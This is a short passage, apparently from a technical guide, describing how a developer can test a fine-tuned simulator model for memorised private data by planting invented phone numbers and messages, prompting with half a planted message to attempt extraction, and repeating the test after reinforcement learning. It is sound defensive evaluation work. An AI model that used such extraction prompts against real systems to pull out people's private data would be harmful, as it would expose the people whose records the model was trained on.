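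The developer can measure what remains by planting invented phone numbers and messages in the fine-tuning data and counting how often the simulator reproduces them. The test should include attempts to extract them, such as giving the simulator the first half of a planted message. The developer should run the test before and after reinforcement learning, in case the naturalness reward has made copying more common.
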